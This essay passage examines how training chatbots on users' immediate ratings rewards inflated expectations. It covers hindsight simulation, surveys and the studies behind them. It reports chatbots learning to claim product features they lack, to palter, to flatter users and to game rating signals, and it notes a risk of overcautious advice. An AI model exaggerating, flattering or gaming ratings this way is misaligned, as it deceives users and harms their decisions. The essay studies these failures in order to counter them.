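| True chance, actual ratings | 50% | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

The gap between 4.6 and 3.0 comes from a false belief about events. The gap between 3.0 and 3.5 is an affective forecasting error, because she misjudged how pleased or annoyed she would be. The two errors partly cancel out, so her immediate rating is 1.1 points too high.

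In general, let q be the chance she believes in and p the true one. Let G′ and B′ be the ratings she predicts for the good and bad outcomes, and G and B the ratings she would actually give. The total error is then

(q − p)(G′ − B′) + [p(G′ − G) + (1 − p)(B′ − B)]

The first term is the effect of the false belief, and the second is the forecasting error. The size of each depends on which we correct first. If Ruth had learned how she would feel while still believing the good outcome had a 90 per cent chance, her expected rating would have fallen from 4.6 to 3.9. The forecasting error would then have been 0.7 points, in the same direction as the effect of the false belief, because she would have given most weight to the good outcome, which she overrated. Correcting the belief first is more useful here because a developer can show raters what happened more easily than how it will feel.

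### Why training rewards raised expectations

Now suppose Ruth compares two answers about the same headphones. One is that they block drums for about half the people who try them, and the other is that they are superb against drums. She expects to rate the headphones 3.0 after reading the first answer and 4.6 after reading the second. If a point of expected rating counts as a point of reward, she will prefer the second answer 83 per cent of the time. But the headphones are the same, so her later ratings will average 3.5 after either answer, or less after the second if she resents the false promise.

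Training on her choices makes answers like the second more common, even though nobody intended the chatbot to mislead her. Finding better headphones would also raise her expectations, and so her rating, but better headphones may not exist, while overpraise works whenever she believes it. A chatbot could also exploit the other error by dwelling on how blissful the silence will be, which can raise her rating without changing her view of the odds.

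Ruth could protect herself by being suspicious. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses this possibility in a theoretical model where an evaluator tries to pick the answer from the better-informed system. If rewards depended only on how well informed each system seemed, a system could gain by producing answers the evaluator was already inclined to accept. An evaluator can counteract this by choosing carefully which system to reward, but someone rating an assistant after a chat about headphones has little reason to take such care.

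### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, expressed the problem mathematically and tested a remedy. They define a user's utility as the sum of the rewards she receives after the conversation ends:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what she does, θ stands for her preferences, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let EU(s) be the utility she can expect if the world is in state s when the conversation ends. The two values are then, in simplified form,

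Foresight value = Σ b(s) EU(s)
Hindsight value = Σ w(s) EU(s)

where b(s) is the probability that the user gives to state s after the conversation, and w(s) is the probability that a "world model" gives to it. A world model is an AI model that simulates what will happen. The chatbot's answer can change b. It can't change w, provided that the developer keeps the conversation out of the text from which the world model works.

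Suppose headphones that work are worth 1 to Ruth and headphones that don't are worth −1. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the world model estimates a 60 per cent chance that the headphones work, the hindsight value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Both values are too high, because the true value is 0, but praising the headphones won't raise the hindsight value. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to exaggerate.

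Training can still reward chatbots because of errors in the world model. If the model overrates all wireless headphones, training will favour chatbots that recommend them, however honestly the chatbots describe them.

They also prove that the further into the future a rater can see, the closer her choices come to those of someone who sees all of it. After N steps, the part she hasn't seen can change the comparison between two answers by at most

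γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

If the reward at each step lies between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, this limit is 18 when N is 0, about 6.3 when N is 10 and 0.09 when N is 50. The proof assumes that, apart from random noise, the rater correctly adds up what she has seen. The colonoscopy patients, whose memories hardly reflected how long the procedure had lasted, would not meet that condition.

### Three simulated advice settings

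The remedy is to show raters a simulated outcome before they judge the advice. A score given after the rater has seen the advice's real or simulated consequences is called a hindsight rating. A 2024 workshop version of *RLHS* argued that, in theory, delaying the feedback would also help. Simulating the outcomes avoids exposing real people to the results of bad advice.

The three settings were an online shop, restaurant recommendations and a platform for online courses. In each, a customer chose one of three options, which differed in price and eight features, or chose none. The customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture). The chatbot had a table of all the features. The customer could see at most the prices and had to ask about the rest.

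A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought something that failed the requirement scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, a customer who bought the more expensive one scored 0.77. Liang and colleagues call this score the true utility.

Two of Meta's small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as chatbots. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, provided the feedback in place of people. It played the customer, simulated the outcome and compared the chatbots' answers. Each setting used 10,000 comparisons for training. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop setting, with two training methods.

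| What the simulated customer knew when rating | True utility, reward model | True utility, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | −0.71 | −0.51 |
| Also whether the purchase met the requirement | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Customers of the chatbots trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing, yet they rated the service 0.97 and 0.95 on average on a scale from −1 to 1. In the other two settings, immediate ratings also rose during training while true utility fell. Hindsight still helped when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes instead of the large one, and true utility was then 0.12 with a reward model.

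In one example, two televisions had 8K resolution and a third, priced at $1,010, had no stated resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings wrongly called the third the cheapest with 8K, and the simulated customer bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings correctly recommended the $1,438 television.

Training a chatbot on hindsight ratings of a single purchase still allowed another kind of bad advice. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, but couldn't tell from the outcome that a cheaper model would have done as well. The purchase scored 0.81. Raters who see what happens with every option could catch this, and Liang and colleagues found that such full hindsight aligned ratings with utility even more closely. Outside a simulation,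 people rarely see the results of options they didn't choose.

Training on shopping also affected other tasks. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognize invented information, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.50 after training on immediate ratings. After training on hindsight ratings, it was 0.58.

These results depend on how well an AI model can stand in for a human customer. To test this, a group of 30 people compared two chatbots in each of 10 scenarios, and the majority always preferred the same one as the AI model. But a model that agreed with the majority only 80 per cent of the time would still match it in all 10 scenarios about one time in nine. A majority is also easier to predict than an individual. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), an AI model that simulated individual buyers predicted their feedback with 61.6 per cent accuracy.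 A simulated rater may therefore do well when the customer's requirement is stated and everyone would judge it alike, but less well when the advice depends on personal taste.

### People shopping with the trained chatbots

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people in the United States each shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Each person went through one of 10 shopping scenarios. They received a requirement, asked about the items by choosing from set questions, read answers the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

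| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings differed by only 0.05 between a chatbot that left most buyers wanting to return their purchase and one that didn't. With about 100 people per chatbot and the reported spread of ratings, chance could easily produce a difference that small. The hindsight ratings differed by more than a point, far more than chance would explain. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those who gave higher immediate ratings had not detectably made better purchases.

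However, the result supports a weaker claim than the simulations do. Bad advice received higher immediate ratings in the simulations, but the participants in this study rated the misleading chatbot no higher than the honest one. Training a chatbot on their immediate ratings would not have given either kind of answer much of an advantage. The study did not include a version of the chatbot from before either kind of training, so it can't show whether people would have preferred the misleading version to that one.

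The task also made it unusually easy to mislead people. Participants couldn't read reviews or look up a television's specifications, and each shopped only once, so they couldn't learn to distrust the chatbot. The facts they lacked were mostly about the present, and the chatbot already had them in its table. When Helen asks about a job, nobody can look up what her manager will be like. The experiments are therefore more a test of whether ratings encourage false statements about known facts than of whether they encourage overconfidence about the future.

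The chatbots are far smaller and older than those most people use in 2026. A more capable model might exaggerate more convincingly, or it might be better at choosing which product to recommend. Developers also rarely train on one kind of rating alone. For example, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) combined a reward for users' reactions with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

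The participants did not need an 8K television and never took one home. When they learned that the imaginary television was only 4K, they discovered that the chatbot had misled them, but not what the television would be like to watch. Their average rating fell by 1.09 points, which could reflect annoyance at the false answer as much as disappointment with the product. Returning an imaginary television also takes no effort, while real owners may keep something unsuitable because they have grown attached to it or don't want to queue to return it.

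We also cannot tell how much of the 1.09 points came from false beliefs and how much from mistaken forecasts of feeling. To separate them, the researchers would have had to ask participants, before revealing anything, how likely they thought the item was to meet the requirement and how they would rate the service in each case. They would also have needed ratings from people who had lived with the product.

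The way researchers ask for ratings may also affect them. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) makes this argument about RLHF in general, drawing on experiments that test whether people notice when someone has secretly swapped the option they chose. In the shopping study, buyers gave two ratings within minutes and learned one new fact in between, which may have encouraged them to assume they were being asked again because of it. That could make the fall in ratings larger than it would be among people asked only once. It would not explain the difference in true utility, which the researchers calculated from the purchases.

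### What the chatbots claimed

In a follow-up study, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what the training had changed in the same models. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for the truth. For the cheapest item in each shopping scenario, the researchers varied the chatbot's information about the feature the customer wanted and counted how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had it.

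| The chatbot's information | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training on immediate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common in the test. Before the training, 73 per cent of the chatbot's claims that an item had the feature were about items listed as having it, compared with only 39 per cent afterwards. A customer who knew this would have little reason to believe the claim, so exaggeration would stop working. The training therefore harms customers only while they keep trusting the chatbot more than they should.

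The training did not seem to make the model worse at identifying which items had the feature. The researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probabilities of its answers to estimate how likely it considered each statement to be true. After training, its claims matched these estimates less closely, but the estimates were not much less accurate. One would expect this if raters had rewarded encouraging answers regardless of the facts.

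Some of the answers misled customers using only true statements, which is called paltering. For example, an adviser might mention a fund's strong returns but leave out its high risks. Before the training, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's true utility, after controlling for three other kinds of misleading language. After the training, the drop was 0.89. A developer who checked only whether each statement was true would miss paltering, even though it raises expectations just as a lie does.

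An AI model classified the answers, and people who tried the same task agreed with one another only slightly, so the figures for paltering are less certain than those for plain claims about features. The same group tested models it had already trained, so the study is not an independent replication. Liang and colleagues published the original work in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, and its evidence still comes from the same three settings and the shopping study.

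### Feelings that a simulation leaves out

Seeing a simulated outcome corrects what a rater believes about events. Ruth no longer has to guess whether the headphones will block the drums. If the simulation gets the odds right, her ratings will average 3.0 instead of 4.6. But they won't average 3.5, because she has never worn the headphones and still has to imagine how she would feel about them after a month.

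The definitions of foresight and hindsight value don't account for this mistake. Both use the same EU(s), calculated from the user's actual preferences, and differ only in the probabilities. This amounts to assuming that anyone who knows what will happen also knows how good or bad it will be. Wilson and Gilbert began their work on affective forecasting by questioning that assumption.

Showing raters a simulated outcome could even make some of their forecasts of feeling less accurate. Raters see a single fact, such as a television's resolution, and have to give a rating straight away, which is likely to encourage focalism. Raters who compare two outcomes may also care about a difference that an owner with one television would never notice, much like the students who compared four possible totals of book sales.

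If raters exaggerate how bad a failure will feel, training on simulated outcomes could make a chatbot too cautious. Suppose the chatbot could recommend earplugs instead of the headphones, and Ruth correctly predicts that she would rate that advice 3.2. The headphones would score 3.0 with simulated outcomes but 3.5 with her real later ratings. Training on simulated outcomes would therefore favor the earplugs, the worse recommendation, even if the chatbot were honest about the odds.

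The remaining error is probably small for a television's resolution but could be much larger for advice about an illness or disability. Healthy people who imagined life on dialysis were far too gloomy about it, and a simulation that showed them a patient attached to the machine might not have corrected their view.

A more detailed simulation could also describe feelings, for example by telling Ruth that after six weeks she rarely thinks about the drums. Her rating would then depend on the world model's forecast of her feelings instead of her own forecast. This might be an improvement if the model drew on reports from many people who had lived with the same outcome, just as asking former speed daters improved predictions in Gilbert's experiment. But Ruth would have no experience of her own to check the forecast against.

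Outcomes that build up over many conversations are also hard to simulate, and Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a person they like is interested in them. Each time, the chatbot replies that the other person is probably just busy. The reply may be reasonable on any given evening, and a simulation of the next day might show no harm. But after weeks of such replies, the user may still not have faced the possibility that the other person isn't interested.

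## What users' ratings and later reports show

Harm that builds up over many conversations is hard to simulate, so some researchers study what real users do and say. Depending on the study, they record an affective forecast, an immediate rating of the advice, a later evaluation of it, or the user's general well-being.

One person's well-being is weak evidence of whether the advice she followed was good, because so much else affects it. Researchers can learn more by comparing the well-being of large groups of people who had different conversations.

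### Approval of risky conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. For example, a chatbot might tell a user that her neighbours are spying on her, decide for her whether her boyfriend is a bad person, or write the message that ends the relationship. The researchers call this risk "disempowerment potential".

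To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model graded the rest for each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the grades were within one step of a person's grade. That is a lenient standard on a four-step scale, because it counts a conversation as agreement even if a person would grade it mild and the model grades it moderate. The model's grade would still put that conversation in the group that the researchers treat as risky.

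About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk to the user's beliefs, and the other two kinds of severe risk were rarer. But moderate or severe risks of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Users can also rarely judge relationship advice straight away.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated. For all three risks, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of misleading them.

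These are immediate ratings from people who chose to give one, and some of the difference could come from the topic of conversation. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80 per cent of the conversations they rate about relationships and 60 per cent of those about software, whatever the advice. Risky conversations are more often about relationships, so they would be rated above average even if nobody preferred risky advice. Only comparing conversations on the same topic can rule this out.

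The researchers also ran a test that did not depend on which users chose to give feedback. They had a preference model, a reward model like the one described in the previous section, score answers to invented prompts. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes preferred the answer with the greater disempowerment potential. A chatbot trained with it could therefore learn to give such answers.

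Users may also have good reasons for rating risky conversations highly. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to leave some decisions to someone else. A tired man who has a chatbot write his father's birthday message may be as pleased with it a year later as he was that evening. Because the grades measure only the potential for harm, researchers need to know what happened after a risky conversation before they can call a high rating a mistake.

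### Regret and continued belief

Some users returned to the same conversation and described what had happened. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in roughly 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018 per cent), and signs that users had adopted a false belief in roughly 720 (0.048 per cent). They found no case in which a user seemed to have made a value judgement that was not their own, though such a change would be hard to notice.

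Users who had acted against their values often regretted it. They had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners, former partners or relatives, and then felt the words were not theirs. Some messages caused arguments, and some recipients blocked the sender. Most users with false beliefs, however, expressed no regret. Some had ended relationships or lost money because of a supposed conspiracy, and they still believed in it.

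These remarks are later evaluations that users volunteered. Users who regret sending a message may be too annoyed to return to the chatbot, and those who are glad they sent it have little reason to. The figures therefore can't show what share of users regretted following the advice. Sharma and colleagues think the figures probably underestimate how often such harm occurs.

Surveys can reach people who never went back. In *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), a survey by the British price-comparison company Uswitch, 23 per cent of AI users said wrong advice from a chatbot had caused them a real problem, such as a financial loss or a damaged relationship. This is weak evidence, because people had to remember the advice and decide for themselves whether it was to blame. The figure also leaves out anyone who has not noticed that the advice was wrong.

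How much a later rating can correct an earlier one depends on whether people notice that the chatbot's help turned out badly. Suppose Tom has a chatbot write a message to his former girlfriend. He likes it and gives it a thumbs-up, but she blocks him the next morning. If the chatbot asked him to rate the message again that day, he would give it a low rating, and the developer would learn that the first one was misleading. Now suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether her colleagues are plotting against her. It says they are, so she stops talking to them. They become distant in return, and she takes this as proof. A month later, she rates the advice even more highly than she did at first.

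Ruth has lived with the consequences for a month without learning that the answer was wrong. Training a chatbot on her later rating would therefore reward the same bad answer as her immediate one. Waiting longer might not help with Tom either, because by the time the developer asks him a year later, he may have persuaded himself that the break was for the best.

### Flattering advice

In Sharma and colleagues' study, Claude put users' beliefs at risk more often by agreeing too readily with what they already thought than by inventing facts, which was rare. Researchers call such excessive agreement sycophancy. Myra Cheng and her colleagues at Stanford University tested its effects in a study published in *Science* in March 2026.

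Researchers first compared the responses of 11 AI models with those of people. According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), the questions included more than 3,000 requests for advice and 2,000 based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models took the user's side 49 per cent more often than people did, so if people had sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, the models would have done so in about 60. In one case, a user had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. The most popular reply on Reddit told the user to take rubbish home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up and blamed the park.

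More than 2,400 people talked to either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one trusted it more and were more inclined to rely on it in future. They also became surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologize. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, said that users know that chatbots flatter them but don't realize that the flattery makes them more self-centred. If so, users' knowing that a chatbot flatters them may not be enough to protect them from its advice.

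Trust and willingness to use a chatbot again are immediate ratings. The reported results do not show whether people later apologized, or whether those who refused were glad they had. Some who refused may have had nothing to apologize for. But flattery could stop people from finding out that their forecast was wrong. Suppose Ines has quarrelled with her sister and expects apologizing to be humiliating. A chatbot tells her she did nothing wrong, so she doesn't apologize. If her sister would have been relieved and apologized too, Ines will never know, and she may keep thinking the advice was good.

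An immediate rating can help show whether the reasoning behind advice makes sense, even when the rater can't foresee the result. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and others in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system gave bad reasons for it.

Developers could also ask experts instead of users to rate advice. In the two studies in *When AI Gives Advice*, which had 210 participants in total, experts compared answers from AI models with the most popular advice on Reddit. They ranked the AI answers higher overall and for warmth and effectiveness. Experts aren't part of the user's quarrel, so a chatbot can't please them by taking their side, and they may know how similar cases usually end. But they judged effectiveness before anyone had followed the advice, so their rankings were still predictions.

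Users' ratings seem to have made one OpenAI product worse. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Trials with a small number of users had gone well, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. This is the company's explanation of one incident and not an experiment, so it does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

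### A trial with a follow-up

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after people receive advice. They ran a randomized trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the paper's original version, from July 2025, the trial had 2,302 participants who broadly matched the UK's adult population. Each chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions meant to bring a problem to mind. Most then discussed their problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about a hobby or interest.

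Straight after the conversation, participants rated their mood, their well-being and the advice. Two to three weeks later, they rated their mood and well-being again, and reported whether they had followed the advice and whether it had made them feel better. About 95 per cent completed this follow-up, an unusually high rate for a study of this kind, so selective dropout probably had little effect on the results.

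The researchers later enlarged the trial, according to *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026), an article on the Japanese news site ITmedia. The revised version, from August 2026, covers 6,474 people and adds two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Followed advice on a personal problem | 75.6% | 74.6–79.3%, depending on the condition |
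| Followed advice after talking about hobbies | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Well-being straight afterwards, compared with the hobby group | Lower | Lower |
| Well-being after 2–3 weeks, compared with the hobby group | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

People did not seem to be much more careful when more was at stake. In the revised version, more than 65 per cent said they followed advice that could have serious consequences. These are self-reports, and following a suggestion to "talk to your manager" could mean anything from a formal meeting to a remark in the corridor. Even so, a large share of users act on what a chatbot tells them, so mistakes in the advice can affect their lives.

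Members of the hobby group also received advice they could follow, such as which board game to try next. The trial therefore compares two kinds of conversation. Everyone in the trial had one or the other, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

### Effects on well-being

Luettgau and colleagues wrote in the summary of the original version that personal advice temporarily reduced well-being, but in the discussion that conversations temporarily raised it. These statements can both be true if the first compares the advice group with the hobby group and the second compares people's well-being before and after the conversation. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group on a combined scale with a standard deviation of roughly 1. If, for example, well-being had risen by 0.15 points after talking about hobbies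 and by 0.06 after talking about a problem, both groups would feel better than before, but the advice group would have gained less. ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a summary on a personal website in Japanese, describes the revised results as a brief rise in both groups, smaller in the advice group.

The small difference immediately after the conversation is a reason not to judge advice by how people feel at that point. Someone who has just spent 20 minutes discussing her insomnia will probably feel worse than someone who has been discussing his garden, even if the advice about sleep was good. If a developer rewarded a chatbot for users' mood at the end of a conversation, the chatbot could score better by steering them away from their problems and towards more pleasant topics.

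After two to three weeks, the estimated difference in the original version was 0.02 points. The margin of error ran from 0.07 points in favour of hobbies to 0.04 in favour of advice, so on average the advice did not produce even a modest gain in general well-being over a chat about hobbies. The researchers also looked for individual harm and found that depression or anxiety clearly worsened in 6 to 8 per cent of people in each condition, with similar rates whatever they had discussed.

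The advice may still have been useful. Someone a chatbot advises to look for another job will usually still be looking three weeks later. Better advice about a sore shoulder might spare a person some pain without changing how she rates her life, much as students in California liked their weather but were no more satisfied with life overall. Participants also had only one conversation each. The result counts against the idea that one conversation with a chatbot about a problem makes people generally happier, but it does not show that the advice failed to solve the problem.

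It also does not show that chatbots are harmless, because another AI model checked every answer before participants saw it and replaced those that looked harmful. Without this filter, which ordinary users may not have, about 1 per cent of participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful answer.

### Whether the advice had helped

Participants in the trial also answered a question about the advice itself: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" This is a later evaluation, and it avoids many of the problems with questions about life in general. The two groups gave similar answers. People who said they had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, and the gap was the same in both groups.

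Following the advice may have helped people. But they may also have kept up only the suggestions that were already working, or felt that their effort must have been worthwhile. People who were ready to change something might have felt better with any advice, or with none. The researchers could not control who followed the advice, so they could not separate these explanations.

Immediate ratings did predict what people would do. The odds that a person later reported following the advice nearly doubled with each extra point of intention to follow it. People were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. After accounting for intention and surprise, the researchers detected no further effect of how safe, concrete or personally valuable people had thought the advice was. Flattery had no clear effect overall, but in an unplanned analysis, people were more likely to follow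 advice from a chatbot that complimented them or sought their approval.

For training a chatbot, it matters more whether people who rated the advice highly were also more likely to say later that it had helped. The original version of the trial collected both answers from about 2,190 people, but the published analysis uses the ratings to predict who followed the advice, not who felt better for it. If the two answers were closely related, immediate ratings would be a fair guide to how people judge the advice over at least the next few weeks. If not, developers would have direct evidence from real problems, not just imaginary purchases, that immediate ratings can mislead them.

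### Personalized advice over time

Chatbots increasingly remember earlier conversations, which could make their advice fit the user better or just be more persuasive. In the original UK trial, some versions of the chatbot had information about the participant, such as age, health and answers to questions about the problem. People followed the advice of these versions slightly more often (77.7 against 73.6 per cent). At the follow-up, their well-being was 0.05 points higher than among people given impersonal advice, but no higher than in the hobby group.

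Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied chatbot personalization over five days. Each day, 992 people talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about a set relationship topic, such as how to repair a strained friendship. One group's chatbot had access to the previous days' conversations. Another group's had a summary of a long questionnaire that each person had filled in beforehand, and the third group's had no information about the person.

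Participants' views of the chatbot changed during the week, including how competent and useful they thought it was and how close they felt to it. Repeated use explained these changes better than personalization did. Personalization did affect how much people told the chatbot about themselves and how open they were to its advice.

These results suggest that a series of immediate ratings should not be treated as a later evaluation. Suppose Ines rates a chatbot 3 on Monday and 4 on Friday. She may have tried Monday's advice and found that it worked, or she may just have got used to the way the chatbot talks and would have given it a 4 even if she had ignored its advice. A developer who wants to know whether Monday's advice worked has to ask her about it specifically.

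The study also measured "decision regret", but this meant regret about telling the chatbot personal things, not about following its advice. The 992 participants all completed five conversations, so the results leave out people who stopped partway, some of whom may have stopped because they disliked the advice.

Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and others, in which giving a chatbot access to previous conversations made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, but had no detectable effect on their social and emotional health.

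### Which judgements the studies recorded

| Source of evidence | Forecast of feelings | Immediate rating | Later evaluation of the advice | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | No | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Only what users happened to mention | No |
| Cheng's experiments | None reported | Trust and willingness to use the chatbot again | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI's account of GPT-4o | No | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | No | No |
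| *When AI Gives Advice* | No | Rankings by experts | No | No |
| Uswitch | No | No | Problems that people blamed on wrong advice | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues | No | Several ratings of the advice | Whether it made people feel better | Before, straight after and 2–3 weeks later |
| Akbulut and colleagues | No | After each day's conversation | No, only regret about sharing information | Not a main outcome |

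None of these studies seems to have recorded a forecast, an immediate rating and a later evaluation of the same advice. Without the forecast, researchers can tell that people changed their minds, but not whether they had been wrong about events or about their own feelings. The two mistakes need different remedies. When Helen asks about the job, a chatbot could help her predict events by finding out more about the firm, and help her predict her feelings by telling her how people usually feel after a year under a bad manager.

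The UK trial came closest to measuring forecasting errors about real advice on real problems, but it needed one more question. Before participants left, the researchers could have asked how much better they expected to feel in three weeks if they followed the advice, on the same five-point scale they would use later. For those who followed it, the difference between their expected and later ratings would have been the forecasting error.

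## Collecting ratings after the outcome

The researchers in the UK trial had recruited their participants, so they could ask them about the advice weeks later. A developer could also send ordinary users a short survey once they have had time to act on the advice. Real outcomes take longer to collect than simulated ones, but they include how the result feels to the user.

### When to ask

Suppose Helen asks a chatbot about the job in March and moves in June. If the developer surveys her in April, she can only give another forecast. If the developer waits three years, she has to rely on memory, and the model that advised her will probably have been replaced. Her answer could still help train a newer model if the developer has kept the conversation.

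The dating app Hinge had a simpler version of this problem. In 2018 it began asking users about their first dates, and CNN (2018) reported that it could use the answers to recommend better matches. According to Elite Daily's *Hinge's Newest Feature Is Designed To Make Your Next First Date*, people who exchanged phone numbers met an average of four days later, so Hinge waited four days before showing the survey, which had at most two questions. Many couples will not have met by then, and Hinge lets them report a date later.

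*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) used a longer wait to compare visits with and without AI support for the clinician. It drew on calls that Penda Health, a Kenyan healthcare provider, makes to patients eight days after a visit. That may be long enough to learn the outcome of a chest infection, but not of diabetes.

Online platforms also survey users, but usually about things that are over quickly, such as videos, which viewers can judge within minutes rather than the months Helen needs. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) uses questionnaires about individual videos to train a recommender system, the program that chooses what to show each user. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) treats such answers as the best available approximation of satisfaction and checks signals from users' behaviour against them.

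No single survey delay suits a chatbot that gives advice on both headphones and divorce. At the end of each conversation, it could ask the user when they expect to know how things turned out, and send a survey then. Helen might say six months, and a second survey after a year would show whether she had got used to the job. Effortmark's *How to ask about customer satisfaction in a survey* recommends asking about small, vivid, recent parts of an experience. Helen can more reliably say whether her manager treated her fairly this month than sum up her whole year.

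### Whether the advice made the difference

The survey should first ask whether the user followed the advice, and which parts. But the developer should analyse the answers of everyone who received the advice, including those who didn't follow it. Suppose a chatbot advises 2,000 people with back pain, telling a random half to take daily walks and the other half to start a demanding exercise programme.

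| | Follow the advice | Recover if they follow it | Recover if they don't | Recover overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks | 80% | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| Exercise programme | 20% | 90% | 50% | 58% |

More people recover when told to walk than when told to do the exercise programme, because they are more likely to follow the advice. The programme looks better than walking if we compare only people who followed the advice, but that comparison leaves out everyone who didn't, and the few who completed the programme may have been fitter from the start. Comparing everyone who received each kind of advice avoids both problems.

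This comparison doesn't show whether either kind of advice was better than none. If 60 in every 100 people would have recovered anyway, the advice to walk helped only 10, although 70 could truthfully say that things had worked out. Measuring the benefit requires a group that doesn't get the advice. Withholding help for the sake of a comparison is hard to justify, but a developer introducing a feature gradually could choose at random who gets it first.

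Luck matters less as the number of users grows. Suppose one piece of advice works for 60 per cent of people and another for 50 per cent. If one person tries each and only one of them succeeds, there is a 40 per cent chance that the successful person followed the worse advice. With 100 people trying each, the worse advice works for more people only about 7 per cent of the time, and with 1,000 it almost never does. A reward model trained on many later ratings can average out luck in a similar way if it learns which pieces of advice are alike.

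Averaging ratings doesn't remove luck that users have in common. If stock prices rise for a year, everyone a chatbot told to buy stocks will be pleased. Comparing two versions of the chatbot over the same year helps only partly, since the version that recommended riskier stocks may look better just because the market rose.

### Missing replies

Suppose 1,000 users receive a survey, and 700 of them are satisfied with how the advice turned out. Forty per cent of the satisfied users reply, but only 20 per cent of the others do.

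| | All users | Users who reply |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 700 | 280 |
| Not satisfied | 300 | 60 |
| Share satisfied | 70% | 82% |

Surveying a million users would give the same 82 per cent, with more apparent precision. The developer can't tell from the 340 replies alone whether most users are satisfied. The true figure would be 28 per cent if all 660 users who didn't reply were dissatisfied, and 94 per cent if they were all satisfied.

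A better remedy is to choose some of the silent users at random and try much harder to reach them, by telephone or with a payment. In this example, 420 of the 660 silent users are satisfied. If the developer reached 66 of them and found 42 satisfied, it could apply that share to all 660, add the 280 satisfied users who had replied, and get the correct 70 per cent.

The error can change which of two chatbots appears better. Suppose a second chatbot satisfied 60 per cent of its users. If they replied at the same rates as the first chatbot's users, its survey would show 75 per cent satisfied, still below the first chatbot's 82. But if its dissatisfied users were so annoyed that only 10 per cent of them replied, its survey would show 86 per cent, and the worse chatbot would appear better. Training on such surveys would reward a chatbot for making dissatisfied users less likely to reply.

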